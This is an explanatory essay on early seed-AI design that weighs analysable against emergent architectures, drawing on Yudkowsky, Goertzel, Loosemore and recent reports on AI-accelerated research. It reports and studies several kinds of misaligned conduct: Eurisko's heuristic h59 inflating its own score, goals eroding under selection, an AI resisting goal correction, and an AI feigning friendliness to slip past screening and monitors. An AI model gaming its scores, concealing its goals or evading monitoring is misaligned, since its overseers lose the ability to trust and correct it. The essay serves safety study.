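# Predictability versus capability in early seed-AI design: when a less predictable path may be justified

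## What is a seed AI, and what does it mean for its design to be predictable?

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that can understand and improve its own design. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defined it as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". "Friendly AI" means AI that reliably benefits people without harming them, and continues to do so after improving itself.

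A seed AI need not be very capable at the start. Its builders write the first version and the system writes later versions, so early design choices are unusually important. One such choice is whether to build an architecture that the builders can analyse before they run it, or one whose abilities emerge from search or training and may appear sooner.

### The self-improvement loop

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each version of a system designs a better one that is also a better designer. An optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into fast machine code, can compile its own source code and run faster as a result. A second pass gains nothing, because the faster compiler applies the same optimisations. A seed AI would also get better at making improvements. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, described the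 end state as a person telling the system to make a better version of itself and the system doing so with no further help. He thought this more likely than not by the end of 2028.

How fast the loop runs depends on whether each version gains more skill than the next step demands. Suppose the first redesign takes twelve months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. Then *n* redesigns take 12(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) months. With *r* = ½, the total never reaches 24 months, however many redesigns there are. The first ten fit into two years, and the last five of those take about three weeks. With *r* = 1, progress stays at one redesign a year. With *r* above 1, progress slows down because improvements get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. Hardware shortages or slow experiments would raise *r*.

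Yudkowsky's glossary describes a hard takeoff as a rise from human level or below to far above it "over the course of days or hours" (a table elsewhere in the same work allows weeks). He thought this was the most likely outcome, and that a careful builder should plan for it even if it were unlikely. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks.

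AI research today has part of this loop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's own research its Claude models carry out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

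METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, followed with an outside check in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, and that human researchers remain in control. Outsiders can verify only some of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

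A doubled pace is far short of a hard takeoff. Whether it compounds is an open question, and again depends on *r*. If the pace does compound, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that such extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

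### How a first version passes on its errors

A system that redesigns itself has to judge candidate successors by its own standard. Suppose the builders want an AI that writes good software, but they give it the goal of passing as many automated tests as possible. When it designs its successor, it ranks the candidates by how many tests they pass. A candidate whose goal was good software would sometimes fail a test rather than take an ugly shortcut, so it would score lower and be rejected. The chosen successor would keep the builders' mistaken goal and be more capable of pursuing it.

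The same logic makes a system's goals hard to repair. Yudkowsky observed that a system which takes its goals to be correct by definition has a motive to resist changes to them, so he wanted the system to treat its goals as possibly wrong or incomplete. He also noted that a repair can fail without any resistance. A system that rebuilds itself works from its beliefs about what its goals are, so if programmers patch in a correction without changing those beliefs, the correction can be lost the next time the system rebuilds itself.

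Makers of ordinary software can fix its bugs after release. In a hard takeoff there might be no such opportunity, which is why Yudkowsky asked for "zero nonrecoverable errors" in the first version. He thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so he wanted an architecture that could detect and undo them. The nonrecoverable errors were the ones that would disable this ability. How much this should worry a builder depends partly on how quickly each generation designs the next. If each generation takes a year and people examine it before letting it design its successor, they can discard a bad one, provided their examination would reveal the fault.

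### Three meanings of "predictable"

The word "predictable" needs care because a program can be unpredictable to its own programmers, in the sense that they can't foresee each of its actions. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its programmers could not have said which move it would make in a new position without running it. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves.

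They could still predict that it would play legally and try to win, because they had written the rules for legal moves, the definition of a win, and the search that chose moves by looking for a win. A system is predictable in this sense when its designers know which properties it will have. For a seed AI, the most important property is which goal it pursues.

Yudkowsky defines goal-oriented behaviour as acting differently from different starting points in a way that brings the results closer together than the starting points were. His example is a thermostat that turns on the cooling at 74 degrees and the heating at 72. Someone who knows those two settings can predict that the room will stay at about 73 degrees all year without knowing when the heating or cooling will next turn on.

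A forecast of overall performance is different again, and it requires no knowledge of how the system works inside. Modern language models, the networks behind chatbots, offer the clearest case. Such a model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity on a text of *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x₁*, …, *xᵢ₋₁*),

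which is the average surprise per token, so that a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives values measured on OpenAI's internal code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a later model began to produce new results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further large gains between 0.70 and 0.68, and he writes of them: "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

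A developer can have a useful curve for general ability and still not know which abilities will appear at which point on it, or what the model will try to do with them. The curve is also an incomplete measure of ability. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that later stages of training delivered nearly all of OpenAI's progress.

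The argument over seed AI is mostly about predicting a system's properties. Builders would like to know beforehand whether the system has the goal they intended and whether its successors will keep it. They don't expect to foresee the individual actions of a system more intelligent than they are, and a forecast that it will perform well is bad news if it has the wrong goal.

### Analysable and emergent designs

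The builders of an analysable design can inspect its parts and goals and reason about them before running it. In an emergent design, the abilities arise from search, evolution or training, and the builders discover them mainly by testing.

Suppose a programmer writes a planner by hand for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The program contains a list of legal moves, a test for three in a row, and a value for each ending (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). It builds a search tree of every possible sequence of play, of which there are at most 362,880. Working back from the endings, it calculates the value of each move as if the opponent will always reply with the move that is worst for the program, then picks the move with the best guaranteed value. The programmer can prove before the first game that the program will never lose, and anyone can find the line of code that specifies its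 goal.

A neural network could instead learn the same game. It starts as a few thousand random numbers that turn a board position into a preference among the nine squares. It plays many games, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make moves that led to wins more likely. The finished network may play as well as the planner, but the goal isn't written anywhere in it, and its makers know from watching it that it plays well. If it practised against a single weak opponent, it may have learned little beyond how to exploit that opponent's habits, and its practice record would look just as good.

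In this game the builder of the network can close the gap. Nine squares with three possible states each give 19,683 arrangements, many of them impossible in play, and a computer can check the network's choice in every one. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the situations that an AI system might meet in the world do not form a list at all. Testing then means sampling, and a property that held in every test may fail in the next case. The planner's advantage is that the argument for its good behaviour covers positions nobody has looked at. (The advantage has its limits: if the programmer had written the wrong test for a win, the program would have pursued the wrong goal just as reliably. But a colleague could have read the line and spotted the error.)

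Most real systems fall between the planner and the network. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, combines a hand-written search with a trained network that scores positions. Language models are closer to the emergent end. Pachocki says developers train them by a "less interpretable process" and then add techniques that draw out particular abilities.

Developers also put checks around the trained part. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that an online monitor checked every action before it was executed. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Such a check can stop a bad action, but it doesn't help the builders know in advance what the model is disposed to do.

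Advocates of analysable design had something less tidy in mind than the noughts-and-crosses planner. Yudkowsky held in 2001 that any form of thinking people could fully formalise or prove correct would be too simple to contribute much to intelligence. He proposed that people carefully design a bounded architecture, which would contain an open-ended mass of learned content. Analysability is therefore a matter of degree, and two researchers who both favour it may want quite different amounts.

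### The choice before the builders

The builders of a seed AI may have a choice between two designs. One is well understood but needs more time or computing power, or performs worse; this disadvantage is its capability penalty. The other would reach the desired capability sooner, but the builders know its goals mainly from tests.

Competition weakens a careful team's case for waiting. Without rivals, that case would be strong, because a delay postpones the benefits while an inherited error might be permanent. But a rival with a poorly understood system may finish first and gain a first-mover advantage, a lasting influence over what happens afterwards. The careful team's better design would then arrive too late to matter much. The team could switch to the faster design to prevent this, but it would then run the same risk it feared from the rival, who may have chosen their own design for the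 same reason.

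## Why were early builders told to avoid designs they could not analyse?

The rule against designs that builders cannot analyse began as a rule against evolving them. Evolutionary methods were popular among AI researchers in 2001. A programmer using them would copy a program many times, alter the copies at random, test them, keep the best and repeat. Yudkowsky feared that someone would try this on a seed AI, and *Creating Friendly AI* tells builders "Don't use evolution" and argues at length against the method.

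He thought the method was unsafe and wasteful. Over the next twelve years he and his colleagues extended the warning to neural networks and to opaque methods in general.

### What a chess tournament would erase

Yudkowsky's main example is a tournament. The builders start with an AI that has good goals, make many copies, change each copy at random and have the copies play chess. They then copy the winners for the next round.

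Suppose the original AI has a component that checks each of its plans for harm to people. The component never finds any in a chess game, but running it takes 2% of the AI's computing time. Sooner or later a random change disables it in one copy, which then has more time to search for good moves and wins slightly more often. If copies without the check leave 4% more descendants in each round, they grow from one in a thousand to half the population in about 176 rounds, and the builders see only better chess in the results.

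The check would disappear even if running it took no computing time. Random changes damage every part of the program. The tournament removes damage to the move search, because that damage loses games. Damage to parts that don't affect play, such as the check, builds up until they stop working.

The same thing happens to goals. Suppose the AI starts out wanting to help people, and plays chess because it believes winning will help them. That reasoning doesn't improve its play. Yudkowsky expected any set of starting goals to collapse into the simplest one that works, "Win at chess". The loss would matter outside the tournament, because an AI that wants to win to help people would resign a game if winning would hurt someone.

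He also used the example to dispute the common assumption that evolution always produces a drive to survive and reproduce. The tournament would breed an instinct for protecting pawns, which are in danger in every game, but not for protecting the AI's own memory, which is never in danger. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) appears to take the opposite view, that AIs developing under evolutionary pressure would come to value reproduction and would rather spend resources on it than on people. The two claims are compatible if they describe different conditions. A variant gains nothing by wanting copies of itself when programmers do all the copying, but if AIs arrange their own copying, for example by buying computers, the ones that want more copies will have more.

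Builders could try to fix the tournament by testing for whatever they want to keep. Yudkowsky accepted that this might help, since a feature would survive if the tournament selected for it. Goals that respond properly to circumstances would survive if the tests covered a wide enough range of them. But he doubted that any self-contained test could cover a range as wide as the real world's.

### Eurisko

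A real program, Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, had already shown a related failure. It searched for new concepts by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could also write new heuristics. It scored each heuristic's worth, and h59, one of the first it wrote, quickly reached 999, close to the maximum.

In the passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Lenat recalls that he could not understand at first what made h59 so good. After careful monitoring he found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, h59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the code out of their reach. (Another heuristic held that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should go. It was machine-written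 itself, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first.)

The chess tournament goes wrong because its test leaves out something the builders care about, whereas Eurisko's scores went wrong because the program could alter them. This takes no cunning, since a system that keeps whatever scores well will keep a rule that raises its own score.

Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goal system, as Lenat had done, would probably work in the early stages of any AI. But a mature AI would need to improve its goal system, so the seal could not be permanent. He proposed that the AI treat any change that explicitly refers to its goal system as suspect, and refuse to make it until it could predict the results.

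Eurisko offers qualified support for analysable designs. Lenat was able to work out what h59 was doing because a person could read Eurisko's heuristics, but he did so only after h59 had reached the top of the scale. Being able to read the rules did not mean he could foresee what they would do.

### A few careful changes or many random ones

The objection that such methods are wasteful is based on comparing guessing with thinking. Yudkowsky described natural evolution as a method of design and testing in which the designer has zero intelligence. He conceded that a billion blind tries will often beat a few dozen attempts by human designers. But a seed AI could think before each try, and it would have to decide how much thinking to do each time.

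He put this as a budget. The AI has 1,000 units of computing power to spend on improving itself, and testing a proposed change costs 10 units. It could divide the budget in several ways:

| Changes tried | Thought per change | Testing per change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 (blind mutation) | 10 |

Yudkowsky did not estimate how likely each kind of change is to work, and the answer depends on those odds. If a change that gets 90 units of thought has a one in five chance of working, ten such changes have an 89% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A single change would have to be very reliable to beat that. If the problem is harder and each of the ten has only a one in a hundred chance, the chance of at least one success falls below 10%, and a single change given longer thought could easily do better.

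He expected redesigning a mind to be the harder kind of problem. He compared giving a problem to one human with dividing the same weight of brain among ten chimpanzees. Because testing a whole AI takes a lot of resources, he thought it made sense to think hard about a candidate before testing it. Blind trials would be worthwhile only for something as small as a sorting routine. Directed evolution would therefore suit very young AIs, which can't yet think of good changes, and would fall out of use as they matured. Thinking more about a change also means foreseeing more of its side effects, so deliberate design would be safer as well as more efficient.

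Later evidence supports part of this. Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the state of evolutionary computation, observed that nobody evolves nontrivial software from scratch without human intervention, and concluded that doing so takes too much computation. Evolution is still used for smaller tasks. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* lists simulated evolution among many methods for improving machine learning, as a way to find more efficient network architectures.

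### The verdict on evolution

Yudkowsky considered some uses of evolution more dangerous than others. He called undirected evolution, which tests random changes only for performance, unsafe, and he could not think of any way to make it acceptably safe. He mentioned it as a last resort for a world already in the middle of a catastrophe. He thought directed evolution, in which an AI or its programmers design the tournament with Friendliness in mind, might be made to work but would be "substantially less safe than self-modification".

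He used "self-modification" to mean that the AI thinks of a change and compares it with its description of how it works. If that description includes the check for harm and the check's purpose, the AI can see that a change would break the check and reject the change before running it. A feature missing from the description can still be lost, as can corrections that programmers patch in.

He was somewhat less worried about evolving an AI's components separately, each with its own test. A component that started to interfere with the goal system would probably fail its test, and the builders could exclude the goal system from mutation. His other safeguards were to start with an AI that already has well-developed Friendly goals, use tests that distinguish Friendly from unfriendly behaviour, and screen each change as early as possible. A project that did all of this "would probably work out okay",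 though he saw no reason to choose evolution over self-modification.

He worried that other people would choose it anyway. Evolution turns computing power into intelligence without requiring its users to understand much about intelligence, and he thought evolutionary projects might have ten times the funding and hardware of their nearest rivals.

### Would screening catch the faults?

Yudkowsky also considered what should happen if he was wrong about efficiency and whole-organism evolution was the only way to get an AI beyond human level. A Friendly AI might then copy itself, let the copies compete, and screen every mutation for damage to the copies' goals.

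He proposed two layers of screening. A quick screen uses a tenth of the available capacity, but the AI designs it to be sufficient on its own. A full screen then uses all of the capacity. If the full screen catches a fault that the quick screen missed, the builders treat this as a mock catastrophe and abandon the tournament.

The reasoning is that most faults are blatant, and that faults become rarer as they get harder to spot. He suggested that for every fault that slipped past both screens, the full screen would catch about a thousand that the quick screen had missed. The number caught by the full screen alone can therefore warn of escapes. If the full screen has caught a thousand such faults, one has probably escaped. If it has caught none, then by a standard statistical rule the expected number of such catches is at most about three (with 95% confidence), so the expected number of escapes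 is at most about 0.003.

All of this assumes that the faults the screens catch are a fair sample of all the faults. Suppose a proofreader who knows no chemistry reads a chemistry textbook twice, once quickly and once slowly. If the slow reading finds no typing errors that the quick one missed, there are probably few typing errors left. But both readings would miss a wrong boiling point, so the clean result can't be used to estimate how many factual errors of that kind the book contains.

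After many rounds of a tournament, any faults that remain will be ones that the screens can't detect. Suppose a thousand mutations damage the AI's goals but also help it to win. If the screens remove 999 of them, the last one spreads through the population because it wins. Yudkowsky saw that faults could accumulate in this way, but he thought it "unlikely verging on the absurd", because the AIs would understand their own source code and could keep copies of the original AI to spot any drift. Comparison with the original is a safeguard, but it would work only if the fault showed up in whatever the AIs compared.

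An AI might also conceal its faults. The same work describes an AI whose goals have gone wrong and which pretends to be Friendly until it is strong enough to act. Such an AI may produce no near misses. If it can deceive the full screen, it will get past the quick one too, and the warning gauge will stay at zero.

Yudkowsky later gave another reason to distrust a record without failures. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of a discussion about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which posted a summary in January 2014. In the transcript, he said that if he drew a thousand balls from a well-mixed barrel and none was bad, he would trust the next one. But trying something 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world is different, he said, because the last trial does not come from the same barrel.

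Yudkowsky's example was an AI with the goal of making people smile, which at first it can do only by making them happy. The programmers see happy people in every test. When the AI becomes able to produce smiles directly, it stops making people happy, although its goal has not changed. Two of the other participants objected. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, thought that a system with such a crude view of the world would fail long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood what it was doing.

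A single failure of the quick screen is a good reason to stop, whatever the sample, but a long run without failures is only weak evidence about kinds of fault the screens can't recognise, though it is good evidence about those they can.

### The flight recorder

If an AI might disguise its goals, inspecting its present state may come too late. Yudkowsky therefore proposed a "flight recorder" that would let builders recover what the AI was thinking at any earlier moment. They would store the machine's starting state, every input with its precise timing and every change to the source code, then rerun the machine. The rerun would repeat the original exactly, provided the computer works without any randomness and receives the same inputs at the same clock ticks.

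The recorder would let the builders confirm that nobody had slipped in an unrecorded input. More importantly, it would give them unlimited time to look for the moment at which the AI decided to hide something. Without a recorder, a deceptive AI has to defeat only the inspection tools of the day, and it can improve its disguise as the tools improve. With one, the disguise it used on a particular day has to defeat every tool that anyone ever invents. (Unlimited time is useful only while people can still act on what they find. In a hard takeoff lasting days, they might not have a better tool until it was too late to matter.)

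Yudkowsky expected the full version to need a lot of computing, since checking the whole life of a three-year-old AI would take as much as the AI had used in those three years. Regular snapshots would shorten the job. If the builders saved the AI's state every Sunday night, they could reconstruct its state on Thursday night by rerunning four days. But they would still have to log the timing of every keystroke, keep the records on media that nobody can overwrite, and be able to reproduce the hardware exactly. They would also have to write the inspection tools without the AI's help, since it might sabotage the tools.

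He concluded that only very large, well-funded projects would have flight recorders, and that his own institute could not expect to afford one at the start. He also thought a recorder would relieve much more anxiety than risk, but would reduce risk enough to be worth having for a project with plenty of money.

He proposed a "poor man's flight recorder" for everyone else. The AI helps the programmers build a subsystem that summarises the AI's thoughts in readable form and saves the summaries to storage the AI can't alter. The AI must first have learned an ethical injunction, a rule with no exceptions, against concealing its thoughts. The scheme works only if any intention to hide something appears in the summary, the subsystem records it before the AI can act on it, and a person reading the summary recognises it. Developers who read a language model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions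 depend on much the same conditions.

### Why builders could not add safety afterwards

By 2008 the warning covered neural networks too. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that Friendly AI is "not a module you can instantly invent" when the need arises and then add to a finished design. Researchers had spent decades improving neural networks and evolutionary programming without considering this problem, and he thought those methods were incompatible in basic ways with what a Friendly AI would need.

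He objected to neural networks because their users have no idea how the networks reach decisions and can't easily find out. Evolutionary programming produces code that usually does what its users ask under the conditions they tested, but it may also do other things. He thought that a seed AI needed methods that preserve its goal precisely through many rounds of redesign, and that neither of these methods met that requirement.

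"Most of the time" worried him because small risks add up over many changes. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that an AI improving itself might have to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a catastrophe. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that they are ruined at some point is about 63%. Keeping the total risk below 1% requires a chance per change below about one in a hundred million, and no practical amount of testing could establish a figure that low. In the MIRI conversation he said he hoped for proofs about the reasoning behind the changes, so that each change would not add a separate chance of error.

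Yudkowsky often illustrated opacity with a story, retold in *Magical Categories*, about a neural network meant to detect camouflaged tanks for the US Army. In the usual version, researchers train the network on photographs with and without tanks, and it sorts a further set perfectly. It then fails when the army uses it. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The further photographs didn't reveal the problem because they had the same flaw as the training set. Yudkowsky says he has never found an original source, so the story is an illustration rather than evidence.

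He most feared a world with a full catalogue of powerful, public AI techniques, none of which could produce a Friendly AI unless researchers redid three decades of work. He compared this to the Y2K problem, where programmers had failed to foresee a later requirement and the repairs were very expensive.

In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Steinhardt pressed the difference between safety being hard to add late and being impossible to add late. He thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Yudkowsky allowed that builders might reuse individual pieces of an existing AI in a Friendly one, but he did not think they could fit a Friendly architecture over a whole system built without one. Neither man could settle this by argument, because it depends on how well people eventually learn to understand and correct finished networks. At the time,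 people had only primitive methods for doing so.

### The comparison with safety-critical software

Engineers who write software for aircraft or medical devices already had reasons to prefer systems they could analyse. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) collected their views and applied them to AI. People can test a black box, a system they know only by its inputs and outputs, but they can check a system in more ways if they can see inside it.

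One of these is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Like the argument for the noughts-and-crosses planner, the proof covers untested situations, as long as they fit its assumptions. Engineers had used such proofs on flight control systems, rail control systems, pacemakers and the cores of operating systems. Neural networks were poorly suited to such proofs. Nusser, a researcher whom MIRI quotes, wrote in 2009 that engineers in these fields regard neural networks with suspicion even when they are very accurate, because nobody can prove that they will perform well on every possible input.

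Evolved programs were no easier to analyse. Melanie Mitchell explained in her 1998 textbook on genetic algorithms that they are often long and full of irrelevant pieces attached to the part that performs the task. Finding that part by hand is laborious and sometimes almost impossible.

In practice, safety engineering fell short of the ideal. John Fox warned in 1993 that a proof is only as good as the designers' ability to anticipate the conditions in which people will use the system. Bowen and Hinchey reported in 1995 that engineers had applied formal methods to only about a tenth of CICS, a well-known example of these methods in use. MIRI noted that a logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a statistical model with 200 parts, but that it's much less clear whether this holds at 100,000. It also suggested that some of what people call transparency may come from a good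 user interface.

*Trust in AI* (2022) disputes that people need to see inside a system to trust it. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who at first check their own pulse gradually come to trust their pacemakers. These examples show that users can trust black boxes, but they are weaker evidence that builders can do without analysis, because the engineers who designed the pacemaker understood how it worked. Patients also develop their trust through long experience under conditions that hardly change, and each failure harms one patient, after which the manufacturer can still correct the design.

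In the MIRI conversation, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, compared the problem to sending a probe to Mars. Engineers test some parts statistically, prove properties of others and add spare hardware, because a failure would be very costly. Steinhardt drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. He said a Mars probe can be so reliable because its environment is so restricted, and "there's not that much stuff" in space. An AI that acts in the whole world would need methods that can handle surprises, which he expected to be statistical. Yudkowsky agreed that the comparison was imperfect, but thought it understated the difficulty, since a Mars probe does not rewrite itself or become more intelligent than its designers.

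The analogy therefore supports part of the rule. Builders should want more than test results when failure would do great harm, and they should be able to reason about the most critical parts of a system. But the analogy does not show that they could reason about a whole general intelligence this way, since no safety engineer had attempted anything similar.

### Training is not blind evolution

The developers of today's neural networks do not breed them in tournaments. They train them by gradient descent. For a network with parameters θ and a measure of error *L*(θ), the training procedure works out how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter. It then moves all the parameters at once in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

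θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ),

where ∇*L*(θ) is the list of those responses and η sets the size of the step. A blind mutation moves the parameters in a random direction. In a network with *n* parameters, a small random step typically changes the error by about 1/√*n* as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half of the random steps make it worse. For a billion parameters, that makes the random step about 30,000 times less effective. According to *general artificial intelligence threats*, Yudkowsky drew this contrast himself in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, calling natural selection "stupid" by comparison because gradient descent uses the derivative.

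His charge of wastefulness therefore does not carry over from evolution to training, but the argument about erasure does in part. If a check for harm had no effect on the error, its gradient would be zero and gradient descent would not change it, whereas random mutations would gradually break it. But parts of a network are rarely so separate, because the same parameters serve many purposes, and training a network on a new task often damages what it learned before. If the check makes performance worse, gradient descent will weaken it far more efficiently than a tournament would.

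The gradient comes from *L*, the measure of error, so training does not protect qualities that the developers leave out of *L*. Training a network only to win at chess would give it no more concern for people than breeding one for the same purpose would. The trained network is also as hard to understand as a bred one. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that if people could see in detail how language models calculate their outputs, they would find "all sorts of coincidences and hacks".

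Yudkowsky was more lenient about trained systems in the MIRI conversation than his 2008 chapter might suggest. When Amodei asked whether he would put an opaque but reliable vision system inside a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky said he would, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the system only supplied beliefs. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which the rest of the AI can detect and correct, but nothing comparable happens when a goal is wrong. He was much more nervous about procedures that mutate policies, run them in simulation and keep whichever worked best, especially if those policies controlled how the AI rewrites itself. He also said his answer applied only to the algorithms of the time, at the power they then had.

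That compromise depends on keeping the part that forms beliefs apart from the part that chooses actions. A modern language model has no such division, because one network both holds its knowledge and selects its actions. When developers use the model for AI research, it also helps write its successors.

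## Why do other researchers accept designs they cannot analyse in advance?

Many researchers who agreed with Yudkowsky that a general AI could be dangerous still rejected his rule. Some doubted that anyone could build a general intelligence simple enough to analyse. Others thought that developing a theory of safety required studying real systems, or that a project that waited for proof would finish too late to matter.

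### Is general intelligence too complex to analyse?

Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), knew the rule's advocates well. He had been Director of Research at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), which helped fund OpenCog in 2008. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he disputed what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race.

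Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he doubted that a provably safe design was feasible. He suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing power would need some "fundamental unpredictability". He based this on neuroscience, his own design work and his theoretical work on a design called GOLEM, which he thought might offer a path to provable safety but would need far too much computing power to be practical. He therefore left open the possibility of an analysable general intelligence in theory, but thought it would take too much computing power to run. He did not measure how much it would need.

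Another AI researcher, Richard Loosemore, had already made a more general argument in *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, a paper for a 2006 workshop on AGI. In what he called a complex system, the parts follow definite rules, but nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole from those rules.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a simple example. It runs on a grid of squares that are either live or dead. A live square survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five live squares keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. No formula gives that number, and people found it by running the program.

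Loosemore thought that intelligence was probably a property of this kind, though he granted that nobody could prove it. If he was right, designers could not calculate a mind's behaviour from its parts. He wanted AI researchers to experiment systematically instead, varying the parts and measuring how the whole performed.

But the Game of Life also supports the reply that a few possible minds may be open to analysis, even if most are too complex. Hobbyists have built working computers inside it, and they can predict what these computers will do because they assembled them from small patterns they already understood. Most large patterns are beyond analysis, but a builder can choose one that isn't.

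A builder can also tolerate considerable complexity if the system's goal stays predictable, as Deep Blue's did. Loosemore's argument undermines the case for analysable design only if a system's goals also emerge from the interaction of its parts. That is a fair description of a language model, so the argument is stronger against the AI developers build today than against every possible AI.

In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, an archive of his mailing-list posts, Loosemore also argued that people who treat intelligence as a form of Bayesian inference (a mathematical rule for updating beliefs on evidence) confuse a description with a mechanism. He thought Ptolemaic astronomers had made the same mistake when they predicted the planets' positions with circles upon circles. Yudkowsky agreed that real intelligence has subtleties missing from the standard theory. This is a problem for anyone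 who hopes for proofs, because a proof about a formal description applies to a real system only if the system works as described.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports a modern case in which a whole behaves differently from its parts. Teams of AI agents produced more effective solutions than single agents did, but the teams' solutions were less aligned. (Alignment is the current term for making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want.) Tests on single agents could have missed this, but the researchers tested whole teams, which is the kind of experiment Loosemore recommended.

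Goertzel also had two objections that would apply even with unlimited computing power. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists may revise. It would also show only that the machine pursues some precisely defined goal, and nobody knows how to define safety or Friendliness precisely. The objection about physics is weak, since it applies equally to pacemakers and flight control systems, where engineers find proofs useful anyway. The objection about goals is serious, because the proofs Yudkowsky hoped for might show that an AI would keep its goal when it modified itself, but not that the goal was the right one.

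In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky urged people to study a challenge "in the best available technical detail, before declaring it impossible". He was answering people who thought a powerful AI could always rewrite itself to escape any constraint, but the advice also applies to Goertzel's doubts. Goertzel strongly suspected, from experience, that analysable general intelligence would take more resources than are available. His suspicion justifies having another plan, but not giving up the search for an analysable design.

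People who accept that minds are too complex to analyse also disagree about what this means for AI. Landgrebe and Smith conclude in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human-level AI is impossible, because nobody can model a system like the brain mathematically in a form that a computer can run. But the makers of language models never tried to model the brain, so this argument would rule out only attempts to build AI by modelling the brain.

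*Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft summary of the Scary Idea, argues that an AGI's concepts will probably be too opaque for people to verify, and that the AGI may exploit any difference between its concepts and ours, with catastrophic results. On this view, unpredictability is a reason not to build the system at all. Goertzel could resist that conclusion only by adding that people can safely build unpredictable systems while the systems are still weak, and learn from them.

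### Can a theory of safety come before the systems?

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought that safety research needed a real design to study. He commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), a post in which Yudkowsky recalled realising that he was not ready to build an AI. Legg understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving Friendliness first and then building a powerful AGI. He thought that anyone who tried this without a concrete design would "probably miss some important things".

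The history of aircraft gives his argument some support. Someone writing safety rules for aircraft in 1850 might have thought of fires and falls, but would be unlikely to think of metal fatigue in a pressurised cabin. Engineers learned how serious this danger was when the Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up in flight in 1954. They could then build a better airliner, but Yudkowsky expected no second attempt after a hard takeoff.

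He replied to Legg that research on Friendliness is AGI research that has already ruled out large parts of the design space as unstable. He added that he had worked out a handful of basic problems that people eager to go ahead did not understand. This shows that theory can find some problems in advance, but not that it can find them all. Another commenter mocked the plan by comparing him to a would-be novelist who spends his whole life thinking about a novel before writing any of it. Nick Tarleton answered that the novelist's approach would sound much more sensible if a bad novel could destroy the world.

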